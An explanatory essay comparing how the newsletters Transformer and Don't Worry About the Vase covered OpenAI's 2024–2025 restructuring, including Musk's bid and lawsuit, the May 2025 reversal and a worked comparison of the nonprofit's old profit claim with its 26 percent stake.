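# How Transformer and Don't Worry About the Vase covered OpenAI's restructuring, 2024–2025

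## The two newsletters and the plan they were covering

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced a plan to end its nonprofit's control of its business. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others had founded the nonprofit in 2015. In May 2025 OpenAI gave up part of the plan and promised that the nonprofit would stay in charge. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who enforce charity law in their states, then agreed not to oppose a recapitalization that would exchange investors' limited claims on profit for ordinary stock. OpenAI completed it on 28 October 2025.

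Two newsletters with many readers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI from doing serious harm, followed OpenAI's restructuring from beginning to end. Transformer is a journalistic publication with an editor and now also a staff. Don't Worry About the Vase is a blog by one writer, Zvi Mowshowitz.

### Transformer

Shakeel Hashim had been a journalist at the Economist and head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, and many of its members regard advanced AI as a grave danger. Hashim began Transformer as a private weekly summary for people in government, universities and nonprofits, and opened it to everyone in 2024. In his launch post he called it "unashamedly opinionated", wrote that AI needed regulation, and listed his ties to effective altruism and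 to a funder of AI safety work. He told the podcaster Daniel Filan, in *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*, that the weekly digest gives most stories a sentence and a link, and the biggest ones a little more. He uses his own articles for reporting and for arguments that people in AI policy take for granted but have never written down.

He did most of this alone until September 2025, when he relaunched Transformer as a newsroom with a managing editor, a reporter in the Bay Area and an opinion section for outside writers. Transformer was therefore still mostly a one-man weekly when it covered the first plan and the reversal, but it had a staff by the time it covered the recapitalization. *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, from October 2025, is an example of the later coverage. It explains the terms of the deal in plain words and points out what they leave unclear. For example,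 a panel of experts must verify any announcement by OpenAI that it has built AGI (artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work), but the explainer says it was unclear how the panel would do that.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that trains reporters and pays for their work, publishes Transformer. Most of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, a foundation known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. According to Transformer, its funders neither choose nor review its stories. The publication says it starts from the view that there is a "non-negligible chance" that AI is about to reshape society and some chance that such systems pose large risks, but it doesn't claim to know how likely any of this is. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, last revised in September 2025, forbids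 staff to own shares in individual companies they cover. A reporter whose spouse works at an AI company may not cover that company. Writers must put criticism to the person or organization concerned before publication, and must disclose the funding when they report on a funder.

The disclosure rule has a gap where OpenAI is concerned. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined the nonprofit's board. The grant equals more than a fifth of the $137 million in cash donations that OpenAI (2024) reports. Transformer's main funder was therefore a large past donor to the charity Transformer was covering, but the rule does not obviously require disclosing this, because a story about OpenAI is not a story about the funder. The grant did not give the funder a financial stake in the restructuring, since a donor earns nothing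 from a gift.

OpenAI has objected to Tarbell's funding of reporters at another newsroom. Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that the company complained to NBC News about an article on its legal threats against nonprofits critical of it. Tarbell had paid the reporter, and one of the groups in the article had helped fund Tarbell. NBC added a disclosure. Tarbell's director replied that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting without addressing its findings. Tani thought the Tarbell fellows had produced real scoops, but still advised editors to be cautious about taking on reporters paid by an outside group.

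### Don't Worry About the Vase

Before writing about AI, Mowshowitz played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally, then worked as a bookmaker and as a trader at firms including Jane Street, according to his former teammate Justin Gary. His blog began with essays on clear thinking and turned to Covid in 2020. In Complex Systems' *Bet on it*, he recalls that someone suggested he replace his weekly Covid posts with weekly AI posts, which grew into a full-time job. He now publishes about five posts a week, all free to read. One is a very long roundup of the week in AI, and others go through a single event piece by piece.

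Mowshowitz usually quotes other people at length and answers them. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, he quotes a passage that recalls Altman's remark that it would not be okay for one group of investors to own all the future value that AGI might create. Mowshowitz replies, "I guess Altman is okay with that now?" He treats his own side's arguments the same way, and in the same post he calls a calculation that values OpenAI at $30.9 trillion "deeply silly."

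Readers can check Mowshowitz's opinions against the evidence because he puts both on the page, but the evidence is mostly other people's reporting. His best-known post on OpenAI is about the board's attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023, and he writes that all the key information was public and that he put it together. He also warns that he shortens and reformats quotations, usually without marking the change, and that he works too fast to check every fact. He invites people to write to him after publication if he has got them wrong, whereas Transformer's writers must contact the target of a criticism beforehand.

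He has declared many interests. Anonymous donors pay for him to write full time, and he says they never try to influence him. He does paid consulting, runs a small policy nonprofit called Balsa Research that works mainly on shipping law, and sits on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality. He calls himself a rationalist but not an effective altruist. In 2021, 2024 and 2025 he helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which was created by the investor Jaan Tallinn and supports a lot of AI safety work.

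One of his declarations is directly relevant to OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, recommended donations to Encode and to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Staff of both had signed Not for Private Gain (2025), an April open letter in which law professors, former OpenAI employees and others urged the attorneys general to stop the restructuring.

The newsletters also indirectly share a funder. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among Tarbell's backers for 2024 and 2025, two of the years in which Mowshowitz advised the fund. The fund has several advisers, so he may not have backed the grant. Still, the two publications drew on the same fairly small network of people and funders, much of it hostile to OpenAI's plan, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected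 publications would be.

### The structure OpenAI adopted in 2019

In its first years, OpenAI was a research charity with no products or revenue. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that the best AI systems would need ever more computing power and that AGI would cost about $10 billion to build, far more than donors would give. They wanted to raise money from investors without giving them control, so that March OpenAI (2019) announced a compromise it called a "capped-profit" company.

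The nonprofit's board controlled a new company, OpenAI LP, which employed most of the staff, did the research and took in the investors' money. Investors got a right to a share of the profits up to a limit fixed in advance, whereas ordinary stock has no such limit. Everything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit. For first-round investors, the limit was 100 times their investment. OpenAI expected to set it lower in later rounds, and Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion that year, was not part of the first round.

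Suppose a first-round investor put in $10 million, with returns capped at $1 billion. If the investor's share of OpenAI's profits eventually comes to $400 million, the investor keeps all of it. If it comes to $3 billion, the investor keeps $1 billion and the nonprofit receives the other $2 billion. The cap would therefore bring the nonprofit money only if OpenAI became enormously profitable. OpenAI expected this if it succeeded, writing in 2019 that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff.

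Every investor and employee also signed an agreement that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, came first, even at the cost of their own returns. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including payouts. Investors had no rights to AGI. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that the nonprofit would govern it. According to Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot*, Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board decided what counted as AGI.

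In November 2023 the directors used their power to dismiss Altman. He and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, threatened to move him and most of the staff to Microsoft, and the board agreed to reinstate him. The nonprofit kept its legal control, but its directors had learned that it was hard to use.

### The plan of 27 December 2024

Thirteen months later OpenAI proposed turning the company into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest for shares at a value that independent financial advisers judged fair. It would also hire its own leadership and staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. *OpenAI considers morphing into a for-profit business that risks triggering Elon Musk* (Ghaffary, 2024) reported the same day that the board was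 still evaluating the plan but looked ready to go ahead.

OpenAI did not say how many shares the nonprofit would get or what would happen to the profit cap. Fortune (2024) said that the limits on investors' returns, and the exception for AGI, would probably change. OpenAI also did not say explicitly that the nonprofit would lose control. Readers had to infer that from who was to run the business.

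A PBC is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of others whom the company affects. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes this as a requirement to advance the mission. The duty is hard to enforce. As Not for Private Gain pointed out, only shareholders can sue a PBC's directors over the balance they strike, and shareholders have little reason to complain that the company is making too much money. Still, Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, was already a PBC, and Understanding AI saw no inherent conflict between being one and taking safety seriously.

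OpenAI first argued that it needed more capital. Its estimate of $10 billion had proved far too low, and large companies were now investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI. If the organizations with the most computing power shape AGI, then a charity that runs an underfunded laboratory controls nothing important, however good its rules. OpenAI had already written in its 2018 Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

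OpenAI added that investors at this scale wanted conventional equity and "less structural bespokeness". It had raised $6.6 billion in the autumn of 2024, and Understanding AI cites a New York Times report that the investment would turn into debt unless the company changed its structure within two years. SoftBank pledged $30 billion in March 2025, but the terms cut that by $10 billion if OpenAI did not complete the conversion by the end of the year. OpenAI also told a court that its competitors could all offer ordinary stock to the researchers it was trying to hire and keep.

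OpenAI's last argument for the plan was that it would benefit the nonprofit itself. Under the 2019 terms, the nonprofit would be paid after every investor and employee, and would receive large sums only if OpenAI made enormous profits. Ordinary shares, by contrast, would have value from the first day. OpenAI argued that owning them would make the nonprofit one of the best resourced in history and allow it to do more than supervise a company.

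These are serious reasons, but most of them support a narrower change than the one OpenAI proposed. The need for capital and investors' preference for ordinary stock are reasons to remove the profit cap, but not to end the nonprofit's control, since a charity can control a company that has ordinary shareholders. OpenAI's one argument against that control was that its board could not directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission. The letter's signatories answered that the board could weigh investors' interests whenever this served the mission, and was barred only from putting them ahead of it. OpenAI's later conduct supports the signatories on this point, because from May 2025 it pursued ordinary stock and nonprofit control together.

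### Who could stop it

Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, was suing the company and had asked a federal court to block the conversion. His case was weak on standing, the right to bring a lawsuit, because donors ordinarily cannot sue a charity over how it uses their money.

Microsoft had leverage as OpenAI's contract partner. It held a capped claim on profits and a license that ended at AGI, and OpenAI could hardly replace the claim with stock and rewrite the license without Microsoft's agreement. In September 2025, OpenAI was still citing a non-binding memorandum with Microsoft when it described its plan.

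The attorneys general had the strongest legal standing to challenge the plan. A charity exists for the public, but letting anyone sue it would invite too many lawsuits, so most states leave such suits to the attorney general. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had authority because OpenAI is incorporated there, and Rob Bonta of California because it has its headquarters and charitable assets there. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a case about a charitable foundation, Delaware's supreme court held that those who control such a body have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets. An act that clearly threatens those goals is outside the corporation's powers and isn't binding, even if directors with no personal interest in it approve it.

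Jennings told the judge in Musk's case in December 2024 that she was reviewing whether the transaction fitted OpenAI's charitable purpose and its directors' duties. Bonta seemed less eager. When Musk tried to bring him into the suit as an involuntary plaintiff, he asked the court to let him out. Jennings's spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that such interventions are rare in Delaware and usually concern nonprofit hospitals. She hired outside lawyers from Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and financial analysts from the investment bank Moelis for this one. Neither official had to sue, and OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, acknowledged in October 2025 that the company had made several changes as a result of its discussions with them.

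The attorneys general also stood to lose some of their own authority. While the nonprofit controlled the business, they could hold the people directing AGI development to a charity's duties. Under the December plan, they would have kept oversight of the nonprofit and its shares but lost oversight of the company building the technology.

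## From the first plan to the May 2025 reversal, and the Musk lawsuit

### The first reactions

On 3 January 2025, a week after OpenAI announced its plan, Transformer covered it in a roundup of news readers might have missed over the holidays. Hashim wrote that OpenAI was "ditching its non-profit structure" and quoted the terms. He called the company "impressively candid" about its motive, which was to please investors.

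Most of the item covered critics' views. Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI until the previous autumn, saw "red flags". He argued that a rich charity on the side could not make up for a company that no longer followed the mission when deciding on prices and safety measures. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, was disappointed that ordinary charitable work would replace the goal of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Leike had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, in May 2024, but the briefing identified him only as a former OpenAI executive.

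Hashim also reported that Musk's lawsuit had "gained new allies". Encode, then called Encode Justice, was an advocacy group best known for backing SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. It had filed an amicus brief, a submission from someone outside the case, arguing that the restructuring would "fundamentally undermine" OpenAI's commitment to put public safety first. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped develop modern neural networks, had endorsed the brief. Encode and Musk wanted the same order from the court but had different interests. The item did not mention that Musk owned xAI, which sells a rival chatbot and stood to gain if OpenAI had trouble raising money.

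Mowshowitz's October 2024 post, *The Mask Comes Off: At What Price*, discussed how much OpenAI would owe the nonprofit, when the conversion was still known only from press reports. He returned to the question a year later. Hashim's January briefing quoted OpenAI's promise of a "fair valuation" but did not discuss what would be fair.

### The $97.4 billion bid

On 10 February 2025, a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Altman refused the same day and offered to buy Twitter from Musk for $9.74 billion. Since nobody can simply buy a charity, Garrison Lovely assumed in Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* that Musk wanted the nonprofit's assets, which were its control of the company and its right to all profits above the caps.

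The offer mattered even though OpenAI was never likely to accept it. According to Obsolete, press reports had valued the nonprofit's shares under the December plan at $37.5 billion and later at about $30 billion. After a $97.4 billion offer, the directors would have had to explain to two attorneys general why the charity should accept about a third as much. Rose Chan Loui, who directs UCLA Law's program on nonprofits, said in *Emergency pod*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that most people saw the bid as a tactic to push OpenAI towards $100 billion, so that a conversion "won't be on the cheap".

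Chan Loui also noted that OpenAI had mentioned only stock as payment. A higher price therefore meant a larger share of the company for the nonprofit and less for everyone else. Investors had valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024, which would make $30 billion about 19 percent of the company and $97.4 billion about 62 percent.

The hostile bid is imperfect evidence of value, because Musk's group was bidding for control as well as profits, and a competitor may pay extra to acquire a rival. Two days after the offer, the group told the court that it would withdraw the bid if OpenAI halted the conversion (Siegler, 2025). Goldman (2025), in *Elon Musk's OpenAI bid creates a legal maze and investor uncertainty*, suspected that Musk wanted the resulting confusion.

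OpenAI's board rejected the bid on 14 February, and Taylor said that OpenAI was not for sale. This is a good answer from a charity that intends to keep control, since it has no obligation to hand its mission to a competitor at any price. It was more awkward from OpenAI's board, which was considering a plan to give up the same control, apparently for much less.

### The lawsuit, from the injunction to the verdict

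Musk first sued in California state court in February 2024 and brought a new case in federal court that August. He said he had given OpenAI about $44 million on the understanding that it would stay a nonprofit. In November he asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have frozen the conversion until trial.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk's request on 4 March 2025, ruling that he had not shown he was likely to win. This was partly because she considered it an open question whether his donations and emails had created a charitable trust, a binding duty to use money for a stated charitable purpose. She offered an early trial on whether the conversion was lawful. She also wrote that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit does serious harm.

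In April, twelve former employees asked the court to hear their view that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots. OpenAI countersued the same month, accusing Musk of trying to slow it down for his own benefit. On 1 May, the judge dismissed some of Musk's claims, including false advertising, but let his fraud and unjust enrichment claims go ahead.

OpenAI then used the case to demand documents from its other critics. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. The subpoena asked for his private messages with California legislators and former OpenAI employees, among other things. At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had entered the case on Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it. Calvin denied that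 Musk had anything to do with Encode's work. Encode's brief did give OpenAI some reason to ask about Musk, but that does not seem to justify demanding messages with legislators. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the subpoenas did not look good.

By the end of that month, the attorneys general had agreed not to oppose the recapitalization. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said they "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Mowshowitz called Musk's suit "the last major obstacle". He wrote that Musk's standing was in dispute but that the judge had made clear the suit otherwise had merit, though he thought the deal would probably still go through.

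The trial began in late April 2026. Musk was now asking the court to undo the for-profit structure, remove Altman from the board, and award about $150 billion in damages, which would go to charity. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The statute of limitations was three years. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach.

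The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). They never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable trust. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk's gifts were unconditional and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo had compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

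Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He said the result creates "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Molo dismissed the time limit as a technical defense. The judge pointed out that an appeal would be difficult because whether Musk sued in time is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's factual findings. She said the evidence for this finding was substantial enough that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

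Mowshowitz correctly forecast the outcome, and the suit was as large an obstacle as he thought. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Faces IPO Challenges Even After Court Victory Over Musk* (2026) described it as a threat to both the restructuring and OpenAI's plans to go public, and within days of the dismissal the company was preparing to file for a listing. But he identified standing as the suit's weak point, and it failed on timing, which he did not mention. He also overstated the judge's rulings. She had found serious questions and let some claims go to trial, but she had not said that they had merit.

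Both newsletters wanted much of what Musk was suing for, but neither treated him as a leader of the opposition. Hashim's remark about allies was about the closest either came. In October 2025 Mowshowitz wondered who would sue over the recapitalization and said only that Musk, "at a minimum, is trying". Neither piece mentioned that Musk ran a competitor, or that in early 2018 he had proposed taking control of OpenAI through a majority stake in a for-profit or a merger with Tesla. This background is a reason to doubt that he was acting for the charity, though it does not make his legal argument wrong.

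### The reversal of 5 May 2025

A year before the verdict, OpenAI dropped the part of its plan that critics most opposed. On 5 May 2025 Taylor announced that the nonprofit would continue to control the business. The business would still become a PBC, with the same mission as the nonprofit. The nonprofit would be a large shareholder, but OpenAI did not say how large its stake would be.

OpenAI still planned to remove the profit cap. Altman told employees that the cap had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many AGI companies. In *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control*, published on 7 May, Mowshowitz answered a similar argument from an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon. He argued that the cap does little harm if competition keeps profits too low to reach it, but still matters if a few powerful companies dominate the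 market, because each could make enormous profits. Investors' insistence on removing the cap, in his view, suggests that they thought such profits were possible.

OpenAI said it had changed its mind after hearing from "civic leaders" and talking with the two attorneys general. About two weeks earlier, Not for Private Gain had asked those officials to keep the nonprofit in control, not just to make sure it got a good price for giving up control. Mowshowitz thought the letter was plausibly a major cause of the reversal, and it may well have been, because OpenAI conceded just what the letter asked for. But Jennings had been reviewing the plan since December, and according to Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, OpenAI had suggested special voting shares for the nonprofit as early as February. Four days before the announcement, the judge had also let Musk's fraud claim proceed.

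Musk's bid also gave OpenAI a financial motive for the reversal. If the nonprofit kept control, OpenAI would have to pay it only for its claim on profits, and Musk's offer, which covered control as well, would be a less useful guide to the price. Neither newsletter discussed this in May or mentioned Musk in its account of the reversal. Mowshowitz did say that the nonprofit had probably lost little money by keeping control, since he doubted that OpenAI would have paid it much more to give control up. He also told readers to treat OpenAI's mention of the attorneys general as in effect an admission that the first plan was illegal. That goes too far, because companies often give way to regulators to avoid a fight, even when they might win.

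### What "control" would mean

Transformer's *Who will 'control' OpenAI?* appeared at the end of the same week. Lynette Bye, who wrote the lead item, noted that OpenAI had not defined "control", but she presumed it meant a majority of the votes. Wired had reported that the nonprofit would be able to appoint and remove the PBC's directors.

The 2019 structure put the mission first, and an attorney general could go to court if the nonprofit's board failed to enforce that. Bye's main concern was that a PBC's directors would have to weigh the mission against profit, whoever appointed them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had explained that the founders chose the 2019 structure over a PBC for this reason. Calvin told Bye that if the nonprofit only appointed directors and the PBC ran things, this was "not really non-profit control in the meaningful sense".

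Chan Loui suggested repairing it by giving the nonprofit a contractual right to veto decisions or to govern future AGI, and by using contracts to stop investors from suing the company for failing to maximize their profits. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee and an organizer of Not for Private Gain, was more pessimistic and had told a Politico podcast that the announcement did "not seem at all like a victory".

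Mowshowitz found the new structure "not ideal but ultimately acceptable". He thought the 2019 arrangement had made OpenAI hard to invest in, which forced it to give investors more of the company. He was willing to trade the profit cap for easier access to capital, but on three conditions.

The nonprofit's control had to be strong enough to guide the development of AI in practice. Voting shares alone would not be enough, because the power to win a shareholder vote is of little use when the company is deciding whether to release a dangerous model next week. The nonprofit also had to receive a share of profits worth as much as its old claim, which by his estimate covered most of the present value of OpenAI's future profits. And it had to spend the money on the original mission. He saw signs that it would instead buy OpenAI's services for other charities, which would make it partly "a marketing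 arm". Leike had made a milder version of this last complaint in January, but Bye's article was about control and did not discuss the money.

Much of Mowshowitz's suspicion came from Wiblin, whom he quoted at length and described as "maximally skeptical and cynical". Wiblin thought OpenAI might be pursuing nearly the same plan under a better name. SoftBank's investment seemed to be going ahead, which he took as a sign that investors expected the nonprofit to be weak enough for them to accept. Wiblin's account also allows for a more innocent explanation, that SoftBank may only ever have wanted ordinary shares without a cap. He conceded that his reading might be wrong and that some people at OpenAI might be sincere.

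Mowshowitz was more hopeful than Wiblin, partly because public pressure had worked, which he had thought "at best highly uncertain". He thought OpenAI could no longer argue so easily that it had to weaken the nonprofit to raise money. The nonprofit's directors were friendly to Altman, but they were established professionals who probably had limits to what they would accept, and outsiders could press for the directors to have more of a say. He also thought the structure could protect Altman if he wanted to do the right thing. An ordinary company that puts safety ahead of profit faces pressure from its investors and perhaps lawsuits, whereas OpenAI's leaders could point to the nonprofit's control. Mowshowitz added that this was "very different" from expecting the board to restrain Altman if he acted recklessly.

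The two newsletters therefore agreed that the reversal was incomplete, though partly because their sources overlapped. Transformer interviewed Chan Loui, and Mowshowitz relied on Wiblin, whose podcast had featured her discussing Musk's bid. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI's side more room, reprinting Taylor's announcement and much of Altman's explanation, while Bye quoted only a few words from the company and otherwise spoke to outsiders. Bye better explained what would happen next, reporting that Jennings had said she would check whether the nonprofit kept "appropriate control" and that Microsoft, which reportedly could block the restructuring, was still negotiating.

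## Was the nonprofit fairly paid?

### The division of October 2025

When OpenAI completed the recapitalization, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26 percent of the new PBC, a stake OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27 percent, worth $135 billion. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent, though Altman reportedly took no shares. Transformer explained that every owner's stake would now grow in proportion to the company.

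The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares later. OpenAI said the warrant would bring "significant additional equity" if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years, but did not say how much equity. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Hedley, Calvin and two staff of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology take the condition to mean a tenfold rise at any time within 15 years. Investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion, so a tenfold rise in the share price would imply a valuation of about $5 trillion. The price would have to grow by nearly 17 percent a year to get there in 15 years.

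Taylor wrote that the deal made the nonprofit one of the best-resourced philanthropic organizations ever and would give it more shares if OpenAI did well. He stressed that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

A year earlier, Taylor had promised that the nonprofit would get "full value for its current stake", according to Fortune (2024). Tax law similarly requires a for-profit that takes over a charity's assets to pay, generally, their fair market value. By that standard, OpenAI had to match the value of the rights the nonprofit gave up, regardless of how rich the Foundation is compared with other charities.

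### What experts told Transformer in 2024

In autumn 2024, before OpenAI announced its first plan, press reports put the nonprofit's likely payment at $37.5 billion. Transformer asked valuation and charity lawyers about that figure at the time, in *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* Even valuation experts could not tell whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion, because the public did not know exactly what the nonprofit owned.

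The best clue to the nonprofit's share of future profits was a tax filing in which OpenAI said it had no "controlled entities". Chan Loui inferred from this that the nonprofit probably had a right to no more than half of the company's future profits. The most it could claim for that right alone would be $78.5 billion, half of OpenAI's $157 billion valuation. But a right to all profits above the caps isn't a fixed percentage, so the filing may be a poor guide to what that right was worth.

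The nonprofit's control of OpenAI also had value. Michael Labriola, a lawyer who had advised another AI company on fundraising, said removing that control would make OpenAI much more valuable to investors. Karen Blackistone, general counsel at an investment firm, saw no legal duty to pay for control separately, but Chan Loui and her UCLA colleague Jill Horwitz thought the nonprofit had to be compensated for everything of value it lost. The May 2025 reversal made this dispute less important but did not end it, because the nonprofit kept only some of its old powers.

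Chan Loui also doubted that the nonprofit's directors would bargain hard, because most people thought they were friendly to Altman. Horwitz worried about enforcement and said that with sums this large, "the law has a way of getting weak". The article's author disclosed that their partner works at Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

Horwitz's fear only partly came true. The attorneys general hired their own financial advisers to check that the deal was fair to the nonprofit, according to *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode with Tyler Whitmer, who signed the statement. This is the best evidence on OpenAI's side, since officials could demand documents that journalists could not see. But outsiders cannot check the advisers' work. When the deal closed, OpenAI had not disclosed the current caps or the terms of the warrant, and Not For Private Gain said a full assessment was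 impossible without them.

### "Potentially the largest theft in human history"

Mowshowitz was much more certain that the nonprofit was underpaid. In his post on the completed deal, he called it "potentially the largest theft in human history", adding "potentially" because the breakup of the Soviet Union might have involved a larger one. He compared OpenAI to a mugger who demands all your money, settles for half and calls the exchange a recapitalization. He put the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and saw a plausible case for more than $500 billion, but left "the full calculation to others".

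Others who followed the deal closely also thought the nonprofit had lost heavily. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* called the end of the caps an "enormous loss" for the nonprofit, possibly of trillions of dollars. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that Mowshowitz quotes, suggested that no charity had ever given up more of the public's money to private interests.

Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, replied that companies such as Patagonia and Change.org had the same "greedy corporate structure", and that the nonprofit's stake was worth almost as much as all of Anthropic. The first comparison works against OpenAI because, as Mowshowitz pointed out, a nonprofit holds 98 percent of Patagonia's shares and another owns all of Change.org's public benefit corporation.

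Transformer reported the dispute more cautiously. It said the deal had "raised questions" and cited a post from the previous week, in which Mowshowitz argued that a fair transaction would leave the nonprofit with more than half of the company. At a $500 billion valuation, half would be $250 billion, or $120 billion more than the Foundation got. Transformer did not mention that its own article a year earlier had given half of future profits as the probable maximum. It also treated every investor's cap as 100 times the original stake, although OpenAI had planned lower caps for later rounds. This error understated the nonprofit's old claim, because lower caps would have left more for the nonprofit.

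### Comparing the caps with the shares

Mowshowitz cites an estimate by the finance columnist Matt Levine that investors and employees could receive at most about $272 billion under the caps. That figure allows a rough comparison of what the nonprofit gets under the old and new rules. Let V be the total, in billions of dollars, that OpenAI eventually pays out to all its owners, including the nonprofit. If the capped owners are paid first, the nonprofit gets V − 272 under the old rules, or nothing if V is below 272. Under the new rules it gets 0.26V. The two amounts are equal when 0.74V = 272, so V is about 368, or $368 billion.

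| Total payouts | Nonprofit under the caps | Foundation with 26 percent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion | +$52 billion |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion | 0 |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion | −$98 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion | −$468 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4,728 billion | $1,300 billion | −$3,428 billion |

The new shares are therefore better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well, and much worse if it does extremely well. Mowshowitz's figure of $250 billion for the nonprofit's loss corresponds to total payouts of about $705 billion, and his figure of $500 billion corresponds to slightly more than $1 trillion.

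However, the $500 billion valuation is roughly what investors will pay today for a wide range of possible payouts, including none if OpenAI fails. This uncertainty makes the old claim more valuable. If OpenAI has an even chance of paying out nothing or $1 trillion, the average payout is still $500 billion. But the old claim would receive $728 billion of the $1 trillion, so it is worth half of that, or $364 billion, compared with $228 billion if a $500 billion payout were certain. If OpenAI has a one in ten chance of paying out $5 trillion and otherwise pays nothing, the old claim is worth $473 billion. The new shares are worth $130 billion in every case. The old claim resembles a call option, a financial contract that pays only above a certain price and gains value as the outcome becomes less predictable.

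Mowshowitz's lower figure, a loss of $250 billion, is possible. Since the Foundation kept $130 billion, its old claim must have been worth $380 billion, or 76 percent of the company at the $500 billion valuation of the time. That is reasonable if OpenAI is, as he says, a bet on extreme upside. His higher figure doesn't fit that valuation, because the Foundation could not have lost more than the remaining $370 billion.

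Mowshowitz may have overestimated the nonprofit's loss because he mistakenly believed that OpenAI's $500 billion valuation excluded the nonprofit's share, which would have made the whole company worth far more. He later added a note correcting the error and apologizing for it, but the post still gives both estimates. The higher estimate is right only if OpenAI is worth about $1 trillion, the valuation at which it reportedly hoped to go public.

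The calculation also depends heavily on Levine's estimate of the capped claims. Mowshowitz thought it was too low at the time, and OpenAI has since raised more money from investors who also have to be paid. If the capped claims came to $500 billion, the nonprofit would do better under the old rules only when payouts exceeded $676 billion. In the example with even odds, its old claim would be worth $250 billion, still more than the $130 billion it received, but the loss would be about half as large. The nonprofit would also have been paid after everyone else, which lowers the value of its claim today.

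The warrant makes up part of the difference. OpenAI's next tax filing, which The New York Times obtained, gave the first public figure for it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the newspaper, reports that the Foundation held $140.2 billion of equity at the end of 2025 and rights to shares worth another $26.8 billion. Those rights are presumably the warrant, and they add about a fifth to the value of the stock. That closes the gap in the examples above only where OpenAI's payouts are modest. If OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies ever, no plausible warrant would give the Foundation as much as its old claim. With payouts of $5 trillion, it would need about 95 percent of the shares to match what it would have received under the caps.

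Not For Private Gain also objected that the warrant pays only if OpenAI's value grows very quickly, which could encourage the nonprofit to favor speed when the public needs caution.

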